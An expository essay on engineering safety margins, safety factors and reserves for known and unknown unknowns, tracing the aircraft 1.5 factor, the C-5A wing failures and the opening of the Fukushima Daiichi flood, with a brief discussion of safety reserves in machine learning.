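# Safety margins and reserves for known and unknown unknowns, from engineering to AI deployment

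## What a margin is, and known and unknown unknowns

A safety margin is the difference between what a system can withstand and what the people in charge of it expect it to face. Most drivers keep one. Under the three-second rule, for example, a driver on a highway stays at least three seconds behind the car in front. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), three seconds is 90 metres, and on almost every journey the driver needs only a fraction of that distance. The rest is there in case the car ahead stops abruptly, perhaps while the driver is looking at the radio.

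Planners of dangerous or expensive systems do the same on a larger scale. Engineers make wings and bridges stronger than the forecast loads require, airlines load more fuel than the route should need, and project managers hold back some money from their teams' budgets. Part of this margin is for problems the planners can name, such as a headwind or a late supplier. Another part is for problems nobody has thought of, and it is much less clear how to decide how large that part should be.

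Even the three seconds did not come from a calculation. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, ask why drivers learn this number and not a nearby one. A rule of 2.9999 seconds would be awkward to use. Two seconds is probably too short for people who react slowly, and three is safe enough that four is unnecessary. So the number reflects some knowledge of brakes and reaction times, and a judgement about how to weigh safety against a quick journey. They think it came out of driving practice, and that someone could perhaps reconstruct the reasoning afterwards, but they see little point in doing so for a rule that works.

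### Margins, reserves and safety factors

A safety factor is the number by which designers multiply an expected load to get the load that the design must survive. If a bridge's designers expect at most 100 tonnes on it and apply a factor of 2, the bridge must carry 200 tonnes, and the margin is the extra 100. As Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, puts the distinction, a factor multiplies and a margin adds; air traffic controllers use an additive margin when they keep a minimum distance between aircraft. (By that test the three seconds are a margin, although Clausen and Cantwell call them a safety factor. Usage in the field is loose.)

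A reserve is money, time, fuel, supplies or people that planners hold back in case conditions differ from the forecast. Unlike the extra steel in a bridge, which works without anyone making a decision, a reserve helps only once someone releases it. Reserves therefore need a drawdown rule that sets who may use them, on what evidence, and what must happen afterward. "Adjustment margin" is a convenient general name for any margin or reserve that lets planners change a plan when the forecast turns out wrong.

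Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but explicit safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual of applied mechanics by W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Toxicologists took up the idea later. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 that regulators set the acceptable daily intake for people at one hundredth of a dose that caused no harm in test animals. Regulators still widely use this factor of 100, which is usually explained as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans.

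Such round numbers may be less cautious than they look. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, a study finds that 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight does not blind rats. Dividing by the customary factor of 10 for moving from rats to humans gives a "safe" dose of 0.4 milligrams. But suppose the experimenters also have statistical ranges for the rat result and for how much more sensitive humans are. Combining the two puts the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams, with at least 90% confidence. Under the rule, doses between about 0.15 and 0.4 milligrams therefore count as safe, even though they could be harmful according to the combined range. People use safety factors to make decisions when they cannot wait for better data, so Clausen and Cantwell regard any verdict of "safe enough" that rests on one as provisional.

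### Risk and uncertainty

Whether anyone can calculate a margin depends on the kind of ignorance it covers. The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). One of his examples is a champagne producer whose bottles sometimes burst. The producer cannot say which bottle will burst next, but the proportion that burst is practically constant, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like glass or labour. Similarly, no single building owner can predict a fire, but an insurer that pools thousands of owners can turn the chance of one into a premium.

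Knight contrasts these with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate how the venture will turn out, and may well have a view on how good that estimate is. But the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to calculate a frequency. Knight calls the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". He treats the difference as one of degree, with every real case falling somewhere between a perfectly uniform group of hazards and a wholly unique judgement.

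Hansson applies the distinction to engineering and widens uncertainty to include cases in which the possible outcomes themselves are unknown, not just their probabilities. He thinks nearly all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that people who treat one as a matter of known probabilities have chosen to simplify it. He lists five things that safety factors are supposed to compensate for: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, imperfect theories of failure, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Only the loads and materials vary in ways that engineers can often describe with a probability distribution, which shows how much of engineering practice concerns uncertainty.

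Even there, the description tends to fail where it matters most. Two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, may fit test data on a material's strength about equally well and agree closely on ordinary specimens. But they can differ enormously in the tails, where the very weak specimens are, and there are often too few data to choose between them. A designer's estimate of how often a beam will be disastrously weak then depends mostly on which curve he picked.

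### The history of "unknown unknowns"

The more popular terms, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", developed among people who bought and built weapons. A known unknown is a quantity or event that planners have listed but whose value or occurrence they cannot predict. An unknown unknown is a condition they have not listed.

Both phrases appeared occasionally in the 1950s and early 1960s, and by the late 1960s they were common in US defence procurement. Hudson Drake, of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, wrote in a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association that companies developing weapons had two sorts of problem to solve: known unknowns, and others that he called "unanticipated unknowns". The same year, Lieutenant General William B. Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The industry soon shortened "unknown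 unknowns" to "unk-unks", and in August 1969 *Fortune* ran an article titled "For Lockheed, Everything's Coming Up Unk-Unks". Congress held hearings that year on Lockheed's C-5A transport aircraft, which faced a projected cost overrun of $2.1 billion, according to EBSCO's *Congress Begins Hearings on Overspending for the C-5 A Galaxy*.

Civil engineers used the terms in much the same way. E. D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer who gave evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining in 1979, described known unknowns as conditions that an engineer can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience. He described unknown unknowns as conditions that neither experience nor theory gave any reason to expect.

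Most people know the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld. At a press briefing on 12 February 2002, when he was US Secretary of Defense, a reporter asked him about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last group tends to cause the difficulty. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he credits a version of the phrase to William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him on a commission on ballistic missiles in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity to mean that it was not happening. In some cases, the countries they were assessing turned out to have better missiles than the briefers had supposed.

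Rumsfeld's terms do not correspond exactly to Knight's. A known unknown can be a risk in Knight's sense, like the bursting bottles, or an uncertainty, like the returns on a new factory. An unknown unknown is always an uncertainty, because nobody can attach a frequency to something they have not identified. Whether a condition counts as unknown also depends on whom one asks, since a danger missing from a ministry's plan may be familiar to a geologist or a mechanic.

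Rumsfeld named three of the four combinations of known and unknown. In 2004 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek named the fourth, the "unknown known", meaning beliefs and practices that people hold but pretend not to know about. His example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. For an organisation, the useful version is something that people inside it know but the organisation does not act on, such as a test result that was filed away and ignored or a warning that never changed the plan. After an accident, an unknown known is easy to pass off as an unknown unknown, but the two need different remedies. An organisation that already had the warning could have dealt with that particular danger, usually with fewer resources than it would need to enlarge its reserves against everything.

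### Where reserves fit among safety measures

Margins and reserves are one of several ways to make a system safe. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, illustrate each. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for example by filling an airship with something other than hydrogen. Safety reserves are the factors and margins described above. A safe-fail system stays safe when it stops working. Their examples are fuses, boiler safety valves, and the dead man's switch that halts a train if the driver lets go. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the design, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

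The fuel, cash and people that planners hold in reserve fit best in the second family, though this stretches an engineering category a little. They add capacity to absorb the hazard without changing the hazard itself. That capacity ties up resources even when nobody uses it. Hansson's encyclopedia entry illustrates this with trees. A thick stem survives storms that would snap a thin one, but a tree that puts its growth into thickness may lose the competition for light to taller, slimmer neighbours.

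The other families can also protect against causes that nobody listed. Without hydrogen aboard, the airship's builder no longer needs a complete list of the ways a spark might reach it. A fuse cuts off excessive current regardless of the cause. But the hazard may be what makes the system useful, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't be made safe by shutting them down.

Varshney and Alemzadeh carry the four families over to machine learning, where programs learn to make predictions from example data. Their version of a safety reserve starts from the worry that the conditions in which people use a model may differ from those in its training data. Write *θ* for the unknown conditions, *R*(*h*, *θ*) for the expected harm from a model *h* under those conditions, and *R*\*(*θ*) for the harm from the best model that anyone could have built had they known *θ*. The designer then looks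 for the model whose worst case is least bad, and can measure the worst case as a ratio or as a difference:

max over *θ* of *R*(*h*, *θ*) / *R*\*(*θ*), or max over *θ* of (*R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*)).

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. The method does not require the designer to know how likely each *θ* is, which is an advantage over calculating average harm. But the designer still has to specify the range of conditions, and the maximum is taken only over that range.

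### The puzzle of a reserve for unlisted problems

The same difficulty arises for every reserve that planners compute from a list. Suppose a project has two listed risks, a one in ten chance of losing $50 million and an even chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $5 million from each, or $10 million in all, and a manager who wants to survive both at once would hold $60 million. If there is a third risk that nobody has listed, neither total includes it, and estimating the first two more carefully will not show how large it is. Project managers keep a "contingency reserve" for listed risks and a separate "management reserve" for work that nobody foresaw. Separating them is sensible, but it does not determine how large the management reserve should be.

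A planner can add a line called "other" to the list. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can capture every uncertainty, and a planner who thinks hard enough can presumably put some number on "something else goes wrong". This seems reasonable, but it does not solve the puzzle, because the planner needs a source other than the rest of the list for that line's probability and cost.

Hansson raises the related problem that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life saved, money that could plainly save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may contain a mistake and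 a mistake would be disastrous. The *Titanic*, whose builders divided the hull into sixteen watertight compartments, carried lifeboats for only about half of those aboard.

The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, but it sets no limit on how many to add. Any calculation may be wrong, so the same reasoning would support a second set of lifeboats, and then a third. Hansson still wants engineers to calculate. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) treat probabilistic analysis, which helps set priorities among known dangers, as a complement to safety factors, which deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. This division of work does not determine how large a safety factor or a reserve should be. Planners have roughly four ways to decide that, and most planners use more than one.

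The oldest basis for a margin is a rule of thumb that has worked. Engineers keep a safety factor because structures built with it have mostly stood up, and they adjust it after failures, so the number may reflect experience whose details no one remembers. The weakness of such a rule is that a new kind of structure may fail in a new way.

Another answer is to use the record of past surprises. Planners who cannot list the next surprise can still measure how far earlier plans went wrong, whatever the cause. Knight saw this possibility when he wrote that we can judge the worth of an estimate only by tabulating instances, which may be one person's judgements across all sorts of situations. The method assumes that future surprises will be about as large as past ones.

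Planners can also hold general-purpose capacity, such as cash, spare time or people with broad training. *Organizing for a Complex World*, a paper on defence programmes in which unanticipated events are certain to occur, recommends that organisations cultivate flexibility and resiliency. This approach helps planners decide what kind of reserve to hold more than how much.

The last is early detection with time to react. A driver with a three-second gap needs only to see the brake lights soon enough, not to know why the car ahead is braking. The size of the reserve then depends on how quickly people notice trouble and respond, both of which planners can often measure. Early detection fails when the trouble gives no sign that anyone is watching for. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe such a case in machine learning, where designers often have a model hand a decision to a human when the example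 lies close to the line between two categories. In regions with no training data, the position of that line is close to arbitrary, so an unfamiliar example can lie far from it and pass as an easy one. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a human examine every example with a rare combination of features, however confident the model appears.

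## Aircraft strength: the 1.5 factor and the C-5A wing

Aircraft designers use the oldest of these methods, a rule of thumb. They estimate the largest loads an aircraft will meet in service, multiply them by 1.5, and design the structure to withstand the result. Aircraft built this way very rarely break up in flight. But engineers disagree about what the extra strength is for, and in the 1960s the manufacturer of the C-5A, a large military transport, gave up much of it to save weight.

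Engineers call the largest expected load the limit load. The structure must carry it without any harmful, lasting change of shape. Multiplying the limit load by 1.5 gives the ultimate load, which the structure must carry without breaking, although it may bend permanently. Engineers then compare the ultimate load with the allowable load, meaning the most that a particular part can carry:

margin of safety = allowable load / (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

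Suppose the limit load on a part is 100 tonnes, so its ultimate load is 150 tonnes. If the part can carry 165 tonnes, its margin of safety is 165/150 − 1, or 0.10. This meaning of "margin" is narrower than the everyday one because it counts only the strength beyond what the factor requires. With a margin of zero, the part could still carry 50 tonnes more than the highest load expected in service.

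### Where 1.5 came from

Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in September 1900 that he was building his machine to hold about five times his own weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) quotes the letter at the start of its history of US Air Force practice. By the 1920s, American designers believed they were working with a factor of about 2. They specified the load at which an aeroplane might break, and assumed that pilots would rarely reach half of it.

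No rule stopped a pilot from flying harder than that. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an Army pursuit plane and recorded 7.8 g. The aircraft's design load was 8.5 g, so the actual factor on that flight was about 1.09. Muller and Schmid conclude that the factor of 2 was more an opinion based on limited data than a property of the aircraft.

As pilots brought back more measurements, designers could define the limit load better and settle on one factor for every type of aircraft. The US Army Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Nobody seems to have calculated the number. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. The three, all current or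 retired NASA engineers, write that the factor, like the rules of baseball, has no single origin.

Muller and Schmid agree that the properties of aluminium supported the choice of 1.5 but did not determine it. Some aluminium alloys break at about 1.5 times the stress at which they start to deform permanently, so a part that only just keeps its shape at limit load would break at about 1.5 times that load. This is a popular explanation for the factor, but the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using the alloy in question. Other materials of the period also had different ratios, from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one kind of aluminium sheet.

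Spacecraft have generally used a factor of 1.4, which comes from an Air Force study of the booster rocket for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. The engineers wanted to save weight but were unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, so they paired the 1.4 with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. To make up for the lost strength, NASA updated flight software on launch day to limit the loads during ascent, restricted how spacecraft flew on re-entry, and fitted instruments to check its structural models against real flights.

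Lowering the factor by a given percentage reduces structural weight by a smaller percentage. A study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950 found that structural weight rises roughly with the factor to the power 0.604. Going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and going to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. When NASA's centres agreed on a common standard in the 1990s, the engineers who built robotic spacecraft and those who built crewed ones both chose 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures. They thought a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

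### What the factor covers

Hansson's list of what safety factors are for, given earlier, runs from unexpectedly high loads to human error. Zipay and colleagues give a much shorter list: accidental loads above the limit, bending beyond what the designers allowed for, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They consider it a misconception that the factor also covers mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials, or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. Engineers are supposed to handle those separately, through competent analysis, statistical tests of materials and strict inspection.

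As a matter of physics, Hansson's list seems right. Extra metal helps against both a violent gust and a badly drilled hole, and Zipay and colleagues accept that the factor will sometimes save a badly made part, which they call serendipity. Their objection makes more sense as a rule about how engineers should use the factor. If an inspector passes a misdrilled hole because the factor will cover it, the aircraft has less strength left for a storm. The factor can protect against unforeseen problems only if engineers do not use it up on problems they already know about.

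Aircraft occasionally meet loads above the limit. In March 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that investigators judged considerably beyond its design limit. In April 1979 a Boeing 727 rolled over above Michigan and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. It was badly damaged, but it landed in Detroit with all 89 people on board alive. Such cases are a good reason to have a factor, but they don't show how many more aircraft would have broken up with a factor of 1.4.

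Zipay and colleagues also object to a factor of 2.0 that some spacecraft engineers treated as permission to skip testing. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, the Air Force had payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load but needed modifications to fit the Shuttle. Engineers agreed that they could certify the modifications by analysis alone if they used a factor of 2.0. Other teams copied the number, and it became an informal rule for structures that nobody had tested. But if an analyst misunderstands how load travels through a structure, the calculated load on some part may be wrong, and doubling it may not be enough to keep that part from failing.

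### The same factor with different loads

Even if everyone agrees on what the factor is for, 1.5 does not correspond to any fixed level of safety. A simple model shows why. Suppose the load on a part and its strength both vary from case to case, independently and according to a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). The part fails when the load exceeds the strength. Engineers measure the distance from failure with a reliability index, *β*, which divides the gap between average strength and average load by their combined spread:

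*β* = (mean strength − mean load) / √(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₗ²)

Here *σ*ₛ and *σ*ₗ are the standard deviations of strength and load. Suppose the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The combined spread is √(100 + 56.25), or 12.5, so *β* is 50/12.5 = 4.0. The corresponding probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

Suppose the designers underestimated how much the load varies, and its true standard deviation is 20. The combined spread becomes about 21.4, *β* falls to 2.34, and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 100. The ratio of average strength to average load is still 1.5, but the part is about 300 times more likely to fail. To restore *β* to 4.0, the designers would need an average strength of about 185, or a factor of 1.85.

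(Aircraft designers apply their factor to the limit load, which is near the top of the expected range, and not to the average load. Real aircraft are therefore much safer than these figures suggest.)

Zipay and colleagues use a simpler version of the model to show the effect of lowering the factor. They treat strength as exactly equal to the ultimate load and set the limit load at some number of standard deviations. If that number is three, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, and the probability of a load that high is about 3 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, failure is at 4.2 standard deviations and the probability is about 13 in a million. On these assumptions, the lower factor saves 4% in weight but makes failure about four times as likely. They caution that many other things affect reliability, so the result is best read as a measure of how sensitive the probability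 of failure is to the factor.

### How the C-5A traded strength for weight

The C-5A was meant to carry Army equipment too large for the Air Force's existing transports. The Department of Defense bought it under a new kind of contract that covered both development and production at a fixed price, with firm guarantees of cost, schedule and performance. *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, concluded that the specifications left little margin in any part of the design. Lockheed had guaranteed the aircraft's empty weight, payload, range, and takeoff and landing distances, which depend on one another. For example, a larger wing shortens landings but adds weight, which reduces the payload.

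Lockheed's design had a weight problem before anyone signed the contract. In September 1965 the Air Force told the competing companies about deficiencies in their proposals, and three days later Lockheed submitted a substantial redesign with 600 square feet more wing area. The selection board still unanimously preferred Boeing, but Lockheed's offer was about $300 million cheaper and it won. The aircraft's empty weight had risen from a little over 302,000 pounds in Lockheed's initial proposal to over 318,000 in the formal contract in December. Wind tunnel tests then found more than 14% too much drag, which could have cut the payload by 36,000 pounds over a given distance.

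Lockheed tried titanium, lighter fasteners and a thinner cargo floor structure. It also asked the Air Force to relax 16 specifications. In early 1967 Lockheed and the engine maker, General Electric, offered more thrust if the Air Force would drop the weight guarantee. The Air Force refused, partly because it expected the aircraft to become even heavier without the guarantee. On 1 February 1967 it gave Lockheed 30 days to fix the problem or present a plan, and warned that it might otherwise terminate the contract.

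Lockheed also saved weight by using thinner aluminium in the wing than the contract specified. This took about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) off the whole wing structure but raised the stress in the remaining metal. Its engineers expected better fasteners, improved manufacturing and stricter quality control to compensate.

Lockheed had clear incentives to sacrifice strength to save weight. The Air Force could check the weight on delivery, and Lockheed could have lost the contract if it missed the weight guarantee. A shortened wing life would take years to show. It also carried less of a penalty, at least according to the Air Force's General Counsel, who later held that Lockheed was not responsible for correcting the wing because the contract expressed its service life as a "design goal".

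The thinner metal made the wing more vulnerable to a single very large load, which the factor of 1.5 is meant to cover, and to fatigue, in which ordinary loads gradually open cracks over many thousands of repetitions. Fatigue had a separate factor of four, so Lockheed had to put a test wing through 120,000 hours of simulated flight to demonstrate a life of 30,000 flying hours.

The wing failed both its static and fatigue tests. In July 1969 a test wing that should have held 150% of limit load broke near the fuselage at 124%, a margin of safety of about −0.17. The Air Force attributed this to a design error, and Lockheed strengthened the area. In September 1971 the outer wing broke at 126%. This time the Air Force did not think anyone could make the wing much stronger, so it restricted payloads to 80% of the contract figure instead. The same month, the fatigue test wing had general cracking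 after 15,000 test hours, equivalent to 3,750 hours of flying. Engineers would not normally have expected such cracking until the end of the 120,000-hour test.

By then the Air Force had accepted 40 aircraft. The Secretary of Defense had wanted the C-5A only if it could be ready by the end of 1969, and Lockheed faced a penalty of $12,000 a day for each late aircraft. Lockheed therefore built the aircraft while testing was still under way, and fatigue tests did not start until January 1970, a month after the first delivery.

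### What the Air Force knew in 1967

The weak wing was arguably not an unknown unknown, because the Air Force had received a fairly specific warning in April 1967. A group of more than 20 experts from universities, NASA and the Air Force had reviewed Lockheed's plan for meeting its guarantees. They found stresses above standard design practice, with little or no allowance for what they called "factors of ignorance". They also warned that, if Lockheed had misjudged the aerodynamic loads, the Air Force might have to restrict how the aircraft flew or buy an entirely new wing. GAO found that the Air Force did not have enough test data until September 1971 to see that the wing might need major repair or replacement.

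The possibility was on the list more than two years before the first wing broke. The Air Force did not know where cracks would start, how fast they would grow, or whether the new fasteners would work. To reduce these known unknowns, the experts had suggested seeing whether Lockheed could test the wing and fuselage sooner. Lockheed replied that, because of its production schedule, it could not provide a fatigue test wing before the planned date in 1969.

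Other parts of the trouble were harder to foresee. The 1967 warning did not identify the particular design error that broke the first test wing. After the American airlift to Israel in 1973, the Air Force trained more crews in aerial refuelling, and it later emerged that the stresses of refuelling were making cracks grow faster in the outer wing. A more accurate calculation in 1967 would probably not have included this change in how the aircraft was used, but extra strength in the wing would still have helped.

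The contract made the warning hard to act on. Under a policy of "disengagement", the Air Force avoided approving design details so that Lockheed would remain fully responsible for the result. An official at the Air Force's office in Lockheed's plant told GAO that his office had instructions to stay out of testing, even though its staff had seen Lockheed do questionable things. This is close to the "unknown known" described earlier.

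The Air Force tried to protect itself financially. Four days before accepting the first aircraft in December 1969, it stated in writing that the wing skins were too thin and that it reserved the right to negotiate a settlement. But Lockheed was running out of money, and in May 1971 the two sides replaced the fixed-price contract. Lockheed took a fixed loss of $200 million, and the government released it from liability for defects in aircraft already delivered. Four months later, tests showed how serious the defects were.

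GAO thinks the Air Force had few good choices by that stage, which seems fair, but it had better ones in 1967. The experts expected the aircraft to exceed its guaranteed weight by about 4,000 pounds even with the thin wing. Putting back the missing 10,000 pounds would have raised the excess to roughly 14,000, or a little over 4% of the contract weight. The extra weight would have reduced payload or range somewhat, but the Air Force eventually accepted an even heavier aircraft, with replacement wings that added more than 17,000 pounds.

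### The 7,100-hour limit and the new wing

After the failures of 1971, the Air Force had to decide how long the existing wings were safe to fly. A review team of about 120 engineers estimated that a manufacturing flaw 0.03 inches long would take about 13,000 flying hours to grow to a critical length of about 0.8 inches. They halved this for safety and set a limit of 6,500 hours. In 1975 an advisory group used newer methods and recommended 8,000 hours for planning, with no safety factor. A larger study ending in 1979 lowered the limit to 7,100 hours, less than a quarter of the original 30,000-hour objective. (The 7,100 are standardised hours, adjusted for how hard each aircraft had flown.)

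The Air Force made the remaining hours last by generally limiting ordinary cargo to 25 tons per flight and cutting average use to 1.8 hours a day. It also ordered simulators so that crews could train on the ground. These measures gave it time but sacrificed much of the airlift it had bought the C-5A to provide.

The permanent solution was a new wing, and at first the Air Force planned to buy it much as it had bought the old one. GAO (1975) reported a schedule in which Lockheed would receive the parts manufacturing contract in November 1977, almost two years before fatigue testing of the new design began. The Air Force considered the risk low because the new wing was mostly the old one with different materials and thicknesses. Waiting for the tests would also have meant grounding aircraft. But in April 1976 the Department of Defense told the Air Force to wait until a test wing had completed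 one simulated lifetime, which delayed production by 20 months. By April 1981 the test wing had completed two lifetimes, or 60,000 hours, without major defects.

The programme office's first cost estimate, in November 1974, was $896 million. Independent estimates the following April were $1.04 billion and $1.34 billion, and by May 1981 the figure was $1.55 billion. Part of the increase came from inflation and part from the later decision to replace the outer wing as well. The government paid, and GAO put Lockheed's profit on the modification contracts at over $150 million.

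Some of that money may have paid for a margin the Air Force no longer needed. It had set the 30,000-hour objective when it expected to fly each aircraft for 1,800 hours a year, but between 1973 and 1976 use averaged only 550 to 650 hours. In 1977 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, pointed out that a life of 15,000 to 20,000 hours might keep the aircraft flying until the end of the century, and that cheaper repairs might then be sufficient. The Air Force never reconsidered its objective, and insisted on 30,000 further hours after the modification. At the expected 700 hours a year, that is more than 42 years. GAO agreed that a lower objective could have made cheaper repairs possible, but by 1982 it thought it was too late to change the plan.

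### Could probabilistic design replace the factor?

Because a factor of 1.5 can correspond to a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, some engineers have proposed choosing an acceptable probability of failure first, then estimating how loads and strengths vary and calculating how strong the structure must be. This would put more metal in parts with uncertain loads and less in parts with predictable ones. Muller and Schmid trace interest in this approach among aircraft engineers to the late 1950s and early 1960s.

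The approach worked well on the C-5A once engineers had enough data. For the 1979 study, they took apart a wing from an aircraft that had been in service and examined more than 44,000 holes for cracks. They estimated from the results that the chance of losing an aircraft on a single flight was about 1 in 10,000 at 7,100 hours and 1 in 250 at 7,600. The Air Force could not have predicted such a steep rise from a fixed factor. It also divided the lower wing surface into about 70 zones and set inspections for each according to how quickly it was wearing out.

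Even then, the answer depended heavily on the inputs. An Air Force laboratory used the same assumptions that had produced the 8,000-hour limit and got 11,000 hours, plus or minus 3,000. The review team had halved a single estimate to get 6,500 hours, which was closer to the final 7,100 than either of those figures. This may be partly luck, since the 1979 study used different assumptions about flaws and flying conditions.

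A bigger problem is that the usual calculation assumes the design is correct. In the example with a mean strength of 150, the failure probability was about 3 in 100,000. Suppose one design in a hundred contains an error like the C-5A's, which lowers the mean strength to 124. For those designs, *β* is 24/12.5, or 1.92, and the failure probability is about 2.7%. The average over all designs is then about 3 in 10,000, roughly ten times higher than before, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the designs with errors. More measurements of loads and materials would hardly change this number. An analyst can add the 1-in-100 error rate to the calculation, but has to get it from somewhere else, such as how earlier designs turned out.

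A safety factor is also much easier to check than a failure probability. Lockheed could load one wing until it broke and see that it failed at 124%, short of the required 150%. Confirming a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 this way would take tens of thousands of wings. If Lockheed had worked to a target probability in 1967, it would presumably have calculated the probability from its own predictions about loads and fasteners, which the outside experts doubted.

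Doorn and Hansson reply that engineers need both safety factors and probabilities, and the C-5A's history supports them. After engineers had found and counted the cracks, probabilities helped them decide which zones to inspect and when to stop flying. While the loads were still in doubt, probabilities would have been a poor substitute for the missing metal. But a factor in the contract was not enough either, since Lockheed thinned the wing years before a test showed that it lacked the required strength. In 1978, Muller and Schmid similarly expected engineers to use reliability calculations more often, but thought that airframes would still need some factor of safety.

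## Nuclear plants: the flood at Fukushima Daiichi and the equipment reserves that followed

Engineers could measure the loads on the C-5A's wing in flight, but designers of nuclear plants also have to protect against earthquakes and floods that may be larger than any in the local records. To do this, they choose a design basis, the set of conditions that a plant must formally be able to withstand. Each event in the set is a design-basis event.

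On 11 March 2011 a tsunami more than four times as high as the one the plant was originally designed to withstand flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. It knocked out most of the backup power at once, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Many countries then reassessed the hazards at their own plants. American operators also bought portable pumps and generators to use if a plant loses power for any reason, so they serve as a reserve even for causes that nobody has foreseen.

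### How designers choose a flood

Designers have often planned for an event somewhat worse than the worst on record. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), by the International Atomic Energy Agency and about 180 experts, describes this as common practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers took the strongest earthquake recorded in a region, increased its strength to compensate for the short period the records covered, and assumed it would strike at the point closest to the site.

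Suppose floods above a certain height occur on average once in 1,000 years. The chance that a century of records contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chance that at least one occurs during a plant's 40 years of operation is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. Designers who rely on those records will therefore probably find no sign of such a flood, even though 4% is a high risk for a plant that could contaminate the surrounding region.

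The designers of Fukushima Daiichi planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a port in the same prefecture. They had no records of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of earthquakes just offshore, and they took this lack of evidence as support for that height. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had recently struck Chile and Alaska in similar geological settings. But Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off Japan's coast, and the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not plan for it.

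The plant still seemed to have plenty of margin if judged by height alone. The reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level, more than three times the height of the design tsunami and a much larger factor than the 1.5 used for aircraft. But a flood above that level could disable equipment abruptly, because a switchboard works normally until the water reaches it, whereas an overloaded wing usually bends before it breaks.

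Nuclear engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which a small change in conditions causes an abrupt and very large change in the plant's state. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks* finds that Fukushima Daiichi had enough margin against shaking, but that the radiological consequences rose by several orders of magnitude when a tsunami exceeded the design basis. Once the sea rose above the turbine hall floor, large amounts of water could enter through the truck entrance.

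### The loss of power on 11 March 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46 with a magnitude of 9.0. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the systems that remove the heat need electricity. The earthquake cut off outside power, so the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. The shaking had exceeded the design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety equipment.

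The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, kept it out. About ten minutes after that, a wave of 14 to 15 metres came over the walls. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the lower floors of the main buildings, where much of the electrical equipment was. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, a condition known as a station blackout.

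The plant's batteries were meant to power each unit through eight hours of blackout. But in Units 1, 2 and 4, the water also reached the batteries or their connections, and direct current failed over the next 10 to 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors, and they had no procedures for losing both alternating and direct current.

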